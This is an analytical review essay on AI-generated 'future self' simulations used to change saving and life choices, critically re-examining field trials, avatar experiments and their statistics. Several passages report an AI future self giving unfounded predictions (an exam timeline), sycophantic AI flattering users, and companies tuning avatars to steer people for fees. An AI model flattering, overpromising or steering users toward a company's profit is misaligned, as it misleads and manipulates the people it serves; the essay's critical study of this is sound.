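When the later benefit is 150, the simulation corrects a mistake, because Ana would have spent money that she should save by her own considered standard. When the later benefit is 120, she would have been right to spend it, but the simulation leads her to save instead. The face is equally vivid and increases her saving in both cases.

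With these weights, the simulation improves her choice when the later benefit is between about 143 and 167, and worsens it when the benefit is between about 111 and 143. Outside those ranges, her choice stays the same. A weaker simulation that raised her weight to exactly 0.7 would still improve her choice in the first range and would never worsen it.

Nobody knows which kind of simulation the experiments tested, because the researchers measured whether people saved more but didn't ask how much they would want to save on reflection. In the experiment with the smiling faces, both groups had the same figures in front of them, and chance decided who saw which face. The groups averaged 5.20% and 6.76%, and at most one of those averages can be what students like these would endorse after careful thought.

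The best argument that vividness corrects judgement is that it reminds people of something true. Hershfield and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to their present feelings because they forget that their future selves will feel just as strongly. They mention that lung specialists smoke less than other doctors, perhaps because the specialists see damaged lungs every day. Other doctors know the same facts about smoking, but it would be odd to say that seeing the damage distorts the specialists' judgement. Similarly, Ana already knows that she will be 65 one day, and the older woman may only make her take it seriously.

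Imagining the future seems to do little to make people more patient unless the imagined event is pleasant. This is a problem for the argument that it works by reminding people that their older selves will have needs. If that were the reason, imagining a bleak future should also make them more patient, perhaps even more so, since money matters most when one is short of it. Some of the effect may therefore come from the appeal of a pleasant scene. This conclusion is tentative because few studies have used negative events, and money wouldn't necessarily help with an unpleasant event.

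A simulation can also mislead Ana without changing how much she cares about her older self. Rösch and colleagues note that events seem more likely to happen when people imagine them vividly, and that people tend to overestimate the strength and duration of their future pleasure. Suppose the later benefit is really 120, but the house near the coast makes Ana expect 155. Even at her considered weight of 0.7, saving now seems worth 108.5, so she saves. The result is almost the same as when her weight rose to 0.9 and saving seemed worth 108, so a company that found its customers saving more couldn't tell from that alone whether they had come to care more about their future or to believe something false about it.

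Either mistake could last for years. Hershfield and colleagues point out that people usually set their pension contribution once and rarely look at it again, and see this as a reason to show them their future self when they decide. If the simulation pushes Ana to contribute too much, she may keep doing so long after she has forgotten the conversation.

### Reasoning well for someone else's purposes

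Even a simulation that gave Ana's older self exactly the right weight could leave her open to being used. Parmer (2023) explains how in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, arguing that nudges make use of people's tendency to decide by simple rules, many of which are good. For example, people often take the first option that is good enough, which is sensible when choosing a snack because comparing every snack in the shop would take longer than it is worth. Parmer is responding to critics of nudging, who often say that it works by making people reason badly.

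Parmer gives three conditions for a responsible nudge. The rule it relies on should be a good one for the situation. Applying the rule should involve the person's own view of what matters. And seeing a reason to choose differently should be able to stop the rule from taking effect. Parmer admits that researchers have not yet directly tested whether people can stop themselves in this way.

A nudge can meet all three conditions and still be manipulative. In Parmer's example, a grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better, less profitable ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack they judge for themselves to be good enough, and they could have walked on if they had seen a reason to. But they end up with worse snacks because the grocer wanted the profit, and his plan depends on their reasoning normally. Parmer thinks the grocer has exploited their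 ability to guide themselves in order to undermine their autonomy in some other respect, but doesn't say exactly which. This is close to Gorin's point about the man who was manipulated with good arguments, except that the grocer doesn't need to argue.

A talking face may not count as a nudge in Parmer's sense, because merely drawing someone's attention to a consideration usually doesn't, but the screen that follows it could easily be one. Suppose the later benefit is 150 and the conversation raises the weight Ana gives it to 0.7, which is exactly as much as she thinks she should care about her older self. She correctly decides to save more. The app then offers her its own fund, with its 0.5% fee, and she accepts because it is good enough. Accepting a fund that is good enough is a reasonable rule, and she was free to abandon it, but a cheaper fund that would have suited her better was two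 screens further on. Making the simulated older Ana less vivid wouldn't stop the company from getting its fee, because the problem is the order in which the app shows the funds.

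## Effects on behaviour outside the laboratory

In the laboratory experiments with aged faces, most people only divided up imaginary money. Researchers have since shown aged photographs and avatars to pension savers, students and schoolchildren, and tracked their behaviour over the next days or months. The effects are mostly small, and the larger ones come from trials in which people saw their future self and also got help from another person.

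### A pension trial with nearly 49,000 savers

The largest trial, reported in *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023), took place in Mexico in August 2018. Mexican employers pay 6.5% of each salary into a retirement account, and workers can add their own money, but more than 99.5% of account holders add nothing in a given year. The trial included all 48,853 customers of one pension fund who used AforeMóvil, a government app for making voluntary contributions. The researchers sent a random half of them invitations to see an aged photograph of themselves.

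Each person in this group got eight invitations over the month, by email, text message and app notification. Some had a question about how the person would look in old age, some promised a message from their "future self", and others presented the offer as available for a limited time. Anyone who followed the link could take a selfie, which software aged by about 20 years. A man's picture appeared above the question "How much do you want to save so that he lives well?" and a link to the savings page. The control group got messages at the same times that only urged them to save and linked straight to the savings app.

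Of the people invited to see their aged face, 45% visited the page, 28% took a selfie and 10.5% clicked through to the savings page. Of those invited, 412 (1.7%) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5%) in the control group, or roughly one extra contributor for every 430 people invited. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same counts runs from one in 220 to about one in 7,800, so the true effect could be close to zero.

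Before the trial, the team put on record (preregistered) the two measures of take-up it would test: whether people signed up for recurring deposits, and whether they made any voluntary contribution, recurring or one-time. Neither changed significantly. The team later added one-time contributions as a separate measure, explaining that it had overlooked them. The measure is sensible and the team is open about having added it, but testing more outcomes raises the chance of finding a significant one by luck. The result for one-time contributions is only just significant (p is about 0.04, calculated from the counts), and a standard correction for testing three outcomes would make it non-significant. Ana decided to pay in €250 every month, and the photographs had no detectable effect on recurring contributions.

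ideas42's *The Path Forward to Increase Retirement Savings in Mexico* gives a simpler account. The organisation, where Fishbane works, reports a 13% increase in the number of account holders making contributions. The published paper reports a 16% increase in people making one-time contributions and no significant change in people making contributions of any kind.

The group invited to see their aged faces paid in 54% more in total than the control group, but the difference was only about 24 pesos ($1.20) per person invited. A few large deposits could account for much of it, and Robalino and colleagues advise caution. They also estimate that extending the scheme to all 2.2 million users of the app would produce about 470 pesos in savings for every peso spent. In the trial, the figure was about four pesos for every peso spent on developing the filter and its web page, not counting the cost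 of text messages. The larger estimate leaves out the costs of both development and text messages. It also assumes that the scheme would work just as well without texts, even though 40% of first visits to the page came from them.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the aged face. The question about looks in old age brought in 44% of first visits, so curiosity alone may have got people to think about their pension. Robalino and colleagues accept that this extra attention could explain the result. On the other hand, most of the group never saw an aged face, and those who did had to go through a separate website before they could save. Even if the face was responsible for all 57 extra contributors, that is only about one in 120 of the people who took a selfie.

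For comparison, Hershfield, John and Reiff (2018) cite a large American employer where pension plan participation rose from about 37% to 86% after it began enrolling new staff automatically. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because automatic enrolment works largely by not requiring people to do anything, but it shows how much more a change of default can achieve.

### Intentions, knowledge and money

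A smaller field experiment in Chile included a group that thought about its future self without seeing a picture, which most of the laboratory studies lacked. Kausel, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, randomly divided 415 customers of an investment firm into three groups. One group got no reference to a future self, another read a text about theirs, and the third read the same text and saw a digitally aged picture of themselves. Making the future self more vivid increased people's intentions to save for retirement, but the effect on the amount they invested was modest and short-lived. Measuring only intentions, as most of the earlier experiments did, would have made the method look considerably more effective.

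In *The future is now*, Sims, Raposo and colleagues tested the idea at an American community college, where students came from a wider range of backgrounds than those in the original experiments. They randomly assigned 106 students on a compulsory course to see an avatar of themselves at either their present age or an older one. Students who saw the older avatar got more answers right on a financial literacy test and chose "don't know" less often. They were also interested in attending more workshops on investing and retirement, but not more on nearer-term concerns such as credit cards.

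None of these outcomes is actual saving, and the test result may partly reflect guessing. Sims and colleagues found that greater confidence explained the improvement in correct answers, rather than the reverse. More confident students may have learned more, but they may also have guessed instead of ticking "don't know", which would raise their scores if the questions were multiple-choice, as they usually are in such tests.

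### Three weeks with an older self

*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 321 first-year students in the Netherlands. All of them set goals for the coming year, month and week. A third got no further support. Another third spent about five minutes a day on a phone app where they met an avatar of themselves ten years older. The rest came in for three half-hour sessions in virtual reality, where they read out questions to their older self, pulled a lever to "travel" ten years ahead, and answered from the older self's side of the table. These students supplied the older self's answers themselves, whereas Ana's app generates them.

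Both versions made the future self more vivid and helped students feel closer to it, with effects between 0.35 and 0.49 standard deviations. These effects had partly worn off six months later. The most striking result was that the virtual reality group improved much more than the control group on weekly goals, an effect of 0.88 standard deviations.

The Max Planck Society's press release about the trial, *VR simulations can enhance long-term thinking* (2026), describes this as higher "weekly goal completion rates". Instead of counting completed goals, the researchers asked students how far they agreed that they had often thought about their goal, worked hard towards it, and achieved it. A student could score higher by thinking about the goal more without achieving it more often.

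A researcher also helped the virtual reality group set a new goal at the start of each session, while the other students set their weekly goals alone. Expecting to see the researcher again the next week could have motivated students to work, and the researcher could have steered them towards goals they were likely to reach. Students who used the app saw an older self without this help and did no better on weekly goals than the control group. Since the app was also less immersive, the trial can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the human support, as van Gelder and colleagues acknowledge.

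Neither version had a significant effect on monthly goals, impulsivity, grades or self-defeating behaviour such as missing classes. Hershfield, John and Reiff describe an earlier Dutch experiment in which secondary school pupils who received messages from an avatar of their future self for a week reported less delinquency than pupils who interacted with an avatar of their present self. Both studies relied on young people's reports of their own bad behaviour, so neither is very strong evidence, but the newer one followed its students for longer and found no significant effect.

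Daily use of the app also fell quickly, from 41% of users in the first week to 17% in the third. A pension app that relied on regular conversations with an older self might lose users in the same way, unless it kept adding new things for the older self to say.

### Sunscreen, smoking and snacks

The most encouraging large trial concerns sunscreen and used Sunface, a free app that ages a selfie by 5 to 25 years. The app shows users how their face would look after daily sun protection, no protection or weekly tanning (*A Skin Cancer Prevention Facial-Aging Mobile App for Secondary Schools in Brazil*). *Effect of a Face-Aging Mobile App–Based Intervention on Skin Cancer Protection Behavior* (Brinker, Faria and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which involved 1,573 Brazilian pupils in 52 school classes. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes so that pupils who used the app wouldn't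 sit next to pupils who hadn't. In 24 of the classes, medical students taught a 45-minute lesson and projected pupils' aged faces for the whole class to see.

Six months later, the share of pupils in these classes who said they used sunscreen daily had risen from 15.0% to 22.9%. In the other classes it went from 14.9% to 14.5%. After statistical adjustment, Brinker and colleagues estimate one extra daily user for every 13 pupils taught. Most of the gain was among girls, whose daily use rose from 19.8% to 32.0%, while the effect on boys was small and not statistically significant.

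More pupils dropped out of the classes that had the lesson (17.3%, against 6.2% elsewhere), which could have made the lesson look more effective than it was. But even if every dropout is counted as not using sunscreen, use is still 18.9% in those classes and 13.6% in the others. A more serious problem is that the other classes had no lesson, so the pupils may have responded to the medical students, to seeing their classmates' reactions, or just to 45 minutes on skin cancer. The largest effect was on checking one's own skin for signs of cancer, which rose from 25.1% to 49.4%, but Sunface includes instructions on how to do this. The researchers also made the app, and all the results are self-reported.

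Even if the aged faces did cause the improvement, they may be more persuasive about sunscreen than about pensions. A teenager who sees her own skin sagging and spotted is looking at damage that sunscreen could prevent, whereas Ana's hair will go grey whether she saves or not. The Sunface pictures are also partly guesswork. *Photoaging Mobile Apps as a Novel Opportunity for Melanoma Prevention* explains that the developers had to extrapolate from shorter studies, because nobody had followed people for 25 years to see what tanning did to them.

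For smoking, the evidence is promising but thin. Brinker and Seeger (2015), in *Photoaging Mobile Apps*, report that in a randomised trial by Burford and colleagues, seeing aged pictures of themselves increased the quit rate among people aged 18 to 30 by 21%. This could mean a rise of 21 percentage points, which would be remarkable, or a 21% relative increase in a much lower rate, which would be modest. Brinker and Seeger had developed an app based on the same idea, so they had an interest in its success.

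*Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* (Raad, Huijg and van Bodegom, 2026), a study of 659 visitors to a Dutch music festival, provides little further evidence. Some visitors looked at themselves through a Snapchat ageing filter while listening to a three-minute recording about growing old. Others estimated their life expectancy, or danced in a suit that imitates the stiffness and poor eyesight of old age. People who used the filter came to see slightly more benefit in healthy behaviour, but their intentions to behave healthily didn't change significantly. The study had no untreated group, and everyone answered the same questions twice within about ten minutes. More than half of the participants had been drinking or taking drugs. Participants with stronger intentions to behave healthily chose healthier snacks afterwards, but such people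 probably eat better anyway, so this doesn't show that the filter affected anyone's choice.

### How much the effects vary

Possible selves are the people someone hopes or fears they will become, and some programmes try to change behaviour by getting participants to think about them. *Possible Selves Interventions*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, found an average effect of d = 0.284 across 16 studies. An effect of this size means the average participant does better than about 61% of people who didn't take part. The programmes needn't show participants an aged picture of themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide to what simulated future selves can do.

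The same analysis gives a 95% prediction interval from −0.169 to 0.737, so the true effect of a new programme of this kind should fall between slight harm and a large benefit about 95% of the time. More studies would narrow the confidence interval, which shows only how precisely the average is known, but the prediction interval would stay wide because it also includes real differences between programmes. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new programme in ten would do nothing or make things worse.

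Something similar could happen with aged photographs. Yeung and Chung followed their Hong Kong workers for another six months and found that the negative feelings the photographs had caused predicted fewer activities to prepare for retirement. The effect was tiny, and the photographs may also have helped in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to assume that they are harmless.

### Face Retirement

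Companies began using aged faces before any of the large field trials. In December 2012, Merrill Edge, a Bank of America investment service, launched a website called Face Retirement. Visitors gave their age and gender, took a picture with a webcam and saw themselves at later ages. They could share the pictures on Facebook and read about ways to start saving. The head of Merrill Edge cited Stanford research on aged faces in support of the website. The service was for customers with $50,000 to $250,000 to invest, according to Financial Planning's *New Tool Helps Investors Face Retirement, Literally*.

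The site displayed forecasts of the cost of living next to the faces. Financial Planning's *A Look Into the Future Helps Investors Save for Retirement* gives the example of 2047, when prices would be up 222% and a loaf of bread would cost $7.41. That is inflation of about 3.4% a year, a little high but not absurd. The price is alarming mainly because people compare it with what they earn now, although wages will probably have risen by 2047 too.

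In 2014, Merrill Edge announced that almost a million people had used Face Retirement, and that 60% of them had chosen to learn more about retirement and begun to plan for it. The company had no comparison group, and people who upload their photograph to a retirement website have presumably already started thinking about retirement. The announcement included no figures on how much users saved. No independent evaluation of the tool appears to exist, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it increased users' savings, let alone whether it helped them.

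### Whether a more personal system would be as weak

The trials give a company little basis for telling Ana that meeting her older self will make her better off. They also don't show that her app is safe, because most of them tested something much less personal. The Mexican savers saw a still picture and a one-line question, and nobody had asked them about their families or made up a life for them.

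Another experiment in Mexico came closer to this. Shah's *Trying to save for retirement?* describes how a bank's sales staff sat down with customers and a tablet. Some customers answered questions about the life they hoped for, and the software put their answers into a ready-made story about their future, much as Future You does with its template. Of these customers, 4.45% signed up for recurring deposits, compared with 0.11% of those whom staff simply asked whether they would like to save. That is about one extra sign-up for every 23 customers, for the kind of commitment that the aged photographs had not increased.

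There are reasons to be careful with this result. In 2018, Hershfield, John and Reiff described what seems to be the same experiment but gave the figures as about 3% and 1%, a difference of one person in 50. The customers who got the story also spent longer with a salesperson, and some may have signed up because it felt awkward to refuse after talking about their hopes. Shah adds that it is unknown whether people kept up their deposits. But even the smaller estimate is several times the effect of the photographs, and an app with a talking avatar could imitate some of the salesperson's influence at very little cost.

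The content of the story also seems to matter a lot. When the software asked customers about their past as well as their future, only 1.33% signed up, although Shah had expected the questions about the past to help. A company doesn't need to predict which version will work if it can test many on its users and keep the one that brings in the most money. Small improvements would also be worthwhile to it, since Robalino and colleagues estimate that even the weak effect of the photographs would bring in about 4,400 extra contributors among 2.2 million users. The field trials measured the average effect of a few fixed designs, which is probably a poor guide to the effect of the version a company would choose after months of testing.

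## What talking to an AI future self changes, and what face and voice add

Several teams have measured what changes when people talk to an AI-generated future self. Most asked about feelings and plans right after a single session, and none of the experiments below recorded whether anyone saved more money.

### The Future You experiment

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 for a preregistered test of Future You, and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. They randomly assigned people to four groups. The first group answered the questions about their lives and then chatted with their simulated 60-year-old self for 10 to 30 minutes. The second answered the same questions but had no conversation. The third chatted with a generic virtual assistant, and the fourth only filled in the before-and-after surveys that everyone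 completed. The table shows the average change in each group on seven-point scales.

| | AI future self (73 people) | Generic chatbot (103) | Life questions only (76) | Surveys only (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Agency | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
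| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Self-esteem | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 |

Anxiety fell significantly more among people who talked to their simulated future self than among those who only answered questions or surveys. The difference from the generic chatbot group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), which the paper's abstract doesn't make clear. The generic chatbot also reduced feelings of being unmotivated nearly as much as the future self did. The degrees of freedom reported for the anxiety test imply 380 participants, not 344.

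The result for future self-continuity is firmer, because people who talked to the future self gained more than all three comparison groups. But people who only answered the life questions gained about half as much, so some of the benefit seems to come from writing about one's life and hopes.

Optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection and concern for future consequences did not differ significantly between the groups. Agency, the sense of being able to pursue one's goals, differed only because the generic chatbot group scored higher than the survey groups. The result for future consequences does not fit easily with the theory that people neglect their future self because it feels like a stranger. These participants felt closer to their future selves but did not become more concerned about the future, although half an hour may be too short to change a general attitude.

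The comparison groups show that neither answering the same survey twice nor chatting with just any bot can account for the gain in future self-continuity. But no group talked to a chatbot that had read their answers and discussed their future without posing as their future self. No group just looked at the aged photograph either, so the experiment can't show which part of the system caused the gain.

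People in the Future You group may also have repeated back what they had just heard. The designers had the character point out similarities between its goals and the user's, and users then rated how similar they would be to themselves at 60. Similarity ratings rose more than ratings of vividness or positivity. The Future You group also ended up the smallest of the four. If each group started with about 100 people, this one lost roughly a quarter of them, and those who stayed may have been the ones who got on best with the system.

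### Text, voice and talking avatar

In December 2025, Constanze Albrecht, working with Pataranutaporn and colleagues, reported an experiment testing whether the format matters. The 92 participants were Americans aged 18 to 40. Three groups talked for about seven to ten minutes to a version of themselves 30 years older, one group by text chat, one with a cloned voice and one with a talking avatar. A fourth group talked to an assistant with a neutral voice and face. Anthropic's Claude 4 generated the replies in every group.

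All three future selves raised future self-continuity more than the neutral assistant did, by 0.60 points for text, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.76 for the voice. The avatar raised vividness most, by 1.08 points over the assistant, compared with 0.88 for the voice and 0.86 for text. The text and voice groups also saw a still picture of their own aged face, so comparing the three versions shows what speech and movement add but can't isolate the effect of the face itself.

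According to the abstract, the future selves also improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control group, but the experiment's tests don't support this. After adjusting for how people felt at the start, the researchers found no significant difference from the neutral assistant in mood, hope or motivation. Hope rose within each of the three groups, but that alone doesn't show that the future self caused the increase.

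The formats did not differ significantly, and the team concludes that designers can choose whichever is most accessible. Groups of 23 people are too small to support that conclusion. The avatar's lead over text in vividness was 0.22 points, and the published standard errors suggest a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. Text could therefore be slightly better than the avatar, or the avatar could have nearly twice the effect of text.

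A simple comparison of two groups this small will usually miss a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. That would be a large difference between formats, since the average effect of episodic future thinking, compared with not doing it, is only about 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.3 reliably would take about 175 people per format. To show that formats are practically equal, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then test enough people for the whole confidence interval to fit within that limit.

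Participants also reported delays and lip movements out of sync with the avatar's voice. On average, they rated the avatar slightly less realistic (5.41 out of 7) than the text chat (5.71). An avatar without these technical problems might do better.

The format seemed to affect what people talked about. Careers and business made up 52.6% of the text conversations, while reflections on life and the future were the largest topic with the avatar (31.1%) and the voice (26.0%). If this holds up, a company like Ana's might do best to discuss contributions by text and use a face and voice to get her to talk about what she wants from life.

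### Whether it matters that the future self feels real

In the format experiment, people who found the conversation more persuasive or realistic gained more future self-continuity (correlations of 0.39 and 0.35). *Possible You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 209 people aged 18 to 24. Its system interviews users about their interests and creates up to six future selves, each with a portrait, a career and a first-person story. Three careers come from what users say they want, and the system infers the other three. For example, someone who hopes to be an astronaut, a game designer or a travel writer might also meet a future self who is a chef.

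The outcomes, including future self-continuity, hope and career commitment, correlated most strongly and consistently with how authentic people found the material. The team warns that the causation may be reversed, since people who already feel close to their future may find pictures of it more believable. Generally agreeable people might also rate everything highly. To test whether realism causes the outcomes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more or less realistic future selves.

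*Possible You* also reports that seeing several future selves raised future self-continuity compared with browsing a government careers website (p = 0.025), while seeing one did not (p = 0.28). These results are weaker than they sound, because the difference between several and one could be due to chance, and the "multiple selves" group combined people who had seen themselves in six careers with people who had read impersonal descriptions of six careers. Almost half of that group had not seen any version of themselves.

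Albrecht's team also argues that the quality of the language model matters more than the format, because Claude 4 scored 40.8% higher than the older ChatGPT-3.5. But another language model gave those scores, based on conversations with five simulated users. All the human participants talked to Claude 4, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to different models.

### Letters, and what is left a week later

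*Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI future self with people's own imagination. Thirty-six South Korean students and recent graduates described who they would be in three years and wrote that person a letter. A third then wrote the reply themselves, a third received a reply from an AI future self, and a third chatted with one.

People who received an AI letter felt more immersed in their future than those who chatted (6.50 versus 4.50 out of 7), and were more satisfied than those who wrote their own reply. Several said the letter sounded exactly like them, while people in the chat group tended to describe the AI as a friend or a careers adviser. Yet Jeon and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in closeness to the future self, clarity about careers, stress or self-confidence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more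 convincing future self works better, but with 12 people per group, the study is even less able than the format experiment to rule out a difference between groups.

All three groups improved on every outcome right after the exercise. A week later, people still pictured their future more vividly than before the exercise. Average future self-continuity rose from 5.19 to 5.69 right after the exercise but fell to 5.33 within a week, which was no longer a clear gain. The study had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

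Longer studies of AI future selves are scarce. Two small trials tested *Future Me*, a chatbot for young people's mental well-being, one in a single session and the other over a week. In results cited by Albrecht and colleagues, 85% of users valued its help with setting clear goals, but half found that its replies sometimes felt formulaic when they were under stress. The Dutch trial lasted three weeks, but its older selves did not use generative AI to hold a conversation. Its effects on vividness and closeness had partly worn off after six months, so van Gelder and colleagues suggest that people may need booster sessions. A company that earns a fee on savings would therefore have a reason to keep bringing the older Ana back.

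### Whether your own face persuades more than a stranger's

Research on advertising offers the clearest comparisons between a person's own likeness and someone else's. *Self-endorsing versus other-endorsing in virtual environments* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2011) found that people liked a brand more, and were more inclined to buy it, when the advert showed them instead of a stranger. According to Mind Hacks' *Advertising through avatar-manipulation* (2012), the researchers pasted participants' heads onto people in billboards for invented brands, for example onto someone holding up a soft drink.

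In another of their experiments, people wore branded clothes in virtual reality and preferred that brand to the one other characters wore. The researchers attribute this to self-referencing, which means that people take in information differently when they connect it with themselves. They also found that an interactive virtual self had an additional effect, which suggests that a future self who answers questions could be more persuasive than a picture on a billboard.

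Ahn and Bailenson (2014) wrote that even the slightest connection between a person and a virtual self makes a message more persuasive. Stronger connections may make it even more so. *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* reports that for unfamiliar brands, a viewer's picture and name together worked better than the picture alone. Bailenson, Blascovich and Guadagno (2008) also found that people behaved more intimately towards virtual versions of themselves than towards virtual versions of others.

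Likeness may not be enough to change behaviour, though. In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson showed people a virtual self that lost or gained weight depending on how much they exercised. These people then did more voluntary exercise than those whose virtual self stayed the same. Both groups saw themselves, so the difference came from watching their virtual self's weight change with exercise.

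The soft drink findings are weak evidence about pensions. People had no earlier opinion of the invented brands, and they could say they would buy a drink without having to spend any money. The virtual selves were also the participants' present age. For aged faces, the most direct comparison is still the laboratory experiment in which 21 people saw either their own aged face or someone else's, and its result just missed statistical significance.

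The evidence from talking future selves is less favourable. Participants in the format experiment did not rate their own future self as significantly more trustworthy or persuasive than the neutral assistant. Albrecht and colleagues also cite research in which talking heads with the viewer's own face seemed eerier than those with a stranger's. In *Possible You*, some participants saw themselves in a career and others read about it in the third person. Comparing the two groups could have provided a better test, but the paper reports no result for this. A useful experiment for Ana's case would have a 65-year-old stranger tell her the same story and give her the same advice. If she moved the slider just as far, the story would matter more than the face.

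### False memories

AI-made pictures can also change what people think they remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs. After an unrelated task, participants saw either the same photographs again or altered versions, some with soldiers added or signs of climate change removed. People who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the unaltered photographs again, and were 1.19 times as confident in those false memories.

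The photographs showed public and everyday scenes, not the participants' own lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an older study that is a closer parallel. Researchers showed people a fake photograph of an event from their childhood and guided them through imagining it. After three interviews, half of them had a complete or partial false memory of the event.

The risk of false memories is greater for Ana's past than for her imagined future. These results don't show that she will come to believe she has already lived by the sea, since people can't misremember an event that hasn't happened yet. But a simulated future self has to explain how it got from the user's present to its own, and it may add invented details to the low points and turning points the user typed in. Ana might also forget where an idea came from and later remember the house near the coast as something she had always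 wanted. No study appears to have tested either possibility with future selves.

### Distress, false hope and attachment

The studies provide little evidence about how people react to a bad future because the designers mostly avoided showing one. Average anxiety fell after Future You, but individual changes varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.52 points), so some people probably became more anxious. Van Gelder and colleagues recorded no adverse events in three weeks of meetings with an older self, which is reassuring, but neither version was much like Ana's app. In virtual reality, students supplied the older self's words, and in the phone app, the older self encouraged students to consider their future when making decisions. One of Jeon's participants found it "somewhat scary" to read a letter that perfectly imitated their writing style and values. The Hong Kong workers who disliked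 seeing their aged faces are another reason for caution, especially with older users.

False hope is harder to detect, because it looks like success in a survey taken the same afternoon. One participant in the letter study asked the AI how long it would take to pass an exam. It replied that two years should be enough, given the participant's current effort, though it had no way to predict this. Another participant resolved to study hard and pass that year to have the life described in the letter. This may have been the motivation they needed, but a one-week follow-up can't show how they felt if they failed.

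People's own predictions can be more sober than an AI's. One participant who wrote the reply by hand imagined a future self who was bored at work, still single and behind schedule, but fine. In the AI letter that Jeon and colleagues print for comparison, the older self is a busy journalist who is happy and regrets nothing. Two letters prove very little, and the recipient of the AI letter had asked to become a journalist. But the researchers had told the AI to describe a life in line with the user's goals, while people writing for themselves were free to imagine falling short.

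Some participants also got comfort from the AI that they did not get from other people. One said that friends could only offer reassurance, whereas the future self could help with stress. Another told it about things that were hard to discuss even with parents. A third wished that it would say what to do. These comments, made after one session, don't amount to attachment. Use of the Dutch app also fell quickly, which suggests that people don't automatically become dependent on an AI future self.

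A system that always encourages the user might still affect their other relationships over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its main result, describes an experiment with 1,400 American adults, some of whom discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers compared a sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees, with a neutral one, one that challenged people, and no AI. The AI did not pose as anyone's future self, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for Ana. She might take encouragement from her own face less seriously because she knows it is a simulation, or she might find it harder to go back to friends because they can't claim to know her future.

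## How choosing which future to show steers a decision

A company that can simulate one future self can simulate several, so it must choose which ones its users meet. Ana met only the older self who had saved more, not one who had taken a master's degree. A one-sided presentation shows a simulated future self for only one of the options a person is weighing, while a balanced presentation shows one for each option. In December 2025, Poonsiriwong and colleagues published an experiment that tested both with their talking avatars.

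### The life-path experiment

The 192 participants lived in the United States and were 18 to 28 years old. Each described an important decision they were considering for the next year as a choice between two options, and said which way they were leaning. Most decisions were about education, careers or moving. One person was choosing between medical school and trading currencies full time, and another between law school and starting a family. At the start, 107 people leaned towards the option they had typed first (option A), 77 towards option B, and eight towards something else.

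The researchers randomly divided them into five groups:

- 37 people thought the decision over as they usually would, without any AI (the control group)
- 38 met an avatar who had chosen option A
- 39 met an avatar who had chosen option B
- 38 met both avatars, in whichever order they liked
- 40 met both, plus a third avatar who had taken a path that the system invented

The conversations lasted about 7 to 10 minutes in total, so people who met three avatars had only two or three minutes with each. Afterwards, everyone said again which option they preferred. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the team deliberately had the avatars only describe how their lives had gone, without making suggestions.

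The table gives the published results, along with p-values recalculated from the size of each group.

| Change of preference | Avatar group | Control group | Published p | Recalculated p, one-tailed | Recalculated p, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A, after meeting A's avatar | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| To B, after meeting B's avatar | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 5.3% or 2.7% | 0.054 | 0.15 or 0.06 | 0.26 or 0.11 |
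| To A or B, after meeting both | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| To the invented option, after meeting all three | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The team used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. In the first row, ten people moved to option A. If the avatar had made no difference, seven or more of those ten would have been in the avatar group about 17% of the time. The published figure is 6.8%, and it isn't clear where it comes from. Perhaps the team left out people who already leaned towards A, since they couldn't move towards it. But if such people were spread evenly across the groups, that would leave about 17 people in the avatar group and 16 in the control group, and the figure would still be about 15%.

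Another problem with the second row is that the paper gives the control group's shift towards B as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. In a group of 37, 2.7% is one person, which fits the control group's total of four changes, but 5.3% doesn't match any whole number of people. Even with the lower figure, the result isn't significant, yet the abstract states that one-sided avatars "significantly increased" shifts towards the option shown.

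The other two results are better supported. The published p-values match one-tailed tests, but both results still have p-values below 0.05 in two-tailed tests. However, the paper reports five tests of this kind, and none has a p-value below 0.01, the threshold under a strict correction for five tests.

It is also unclear whether meeting only one avatar steered people more than meeting both did. Among people who met both, eight moved to A and five to B, compared with seven and six among those who met only one.

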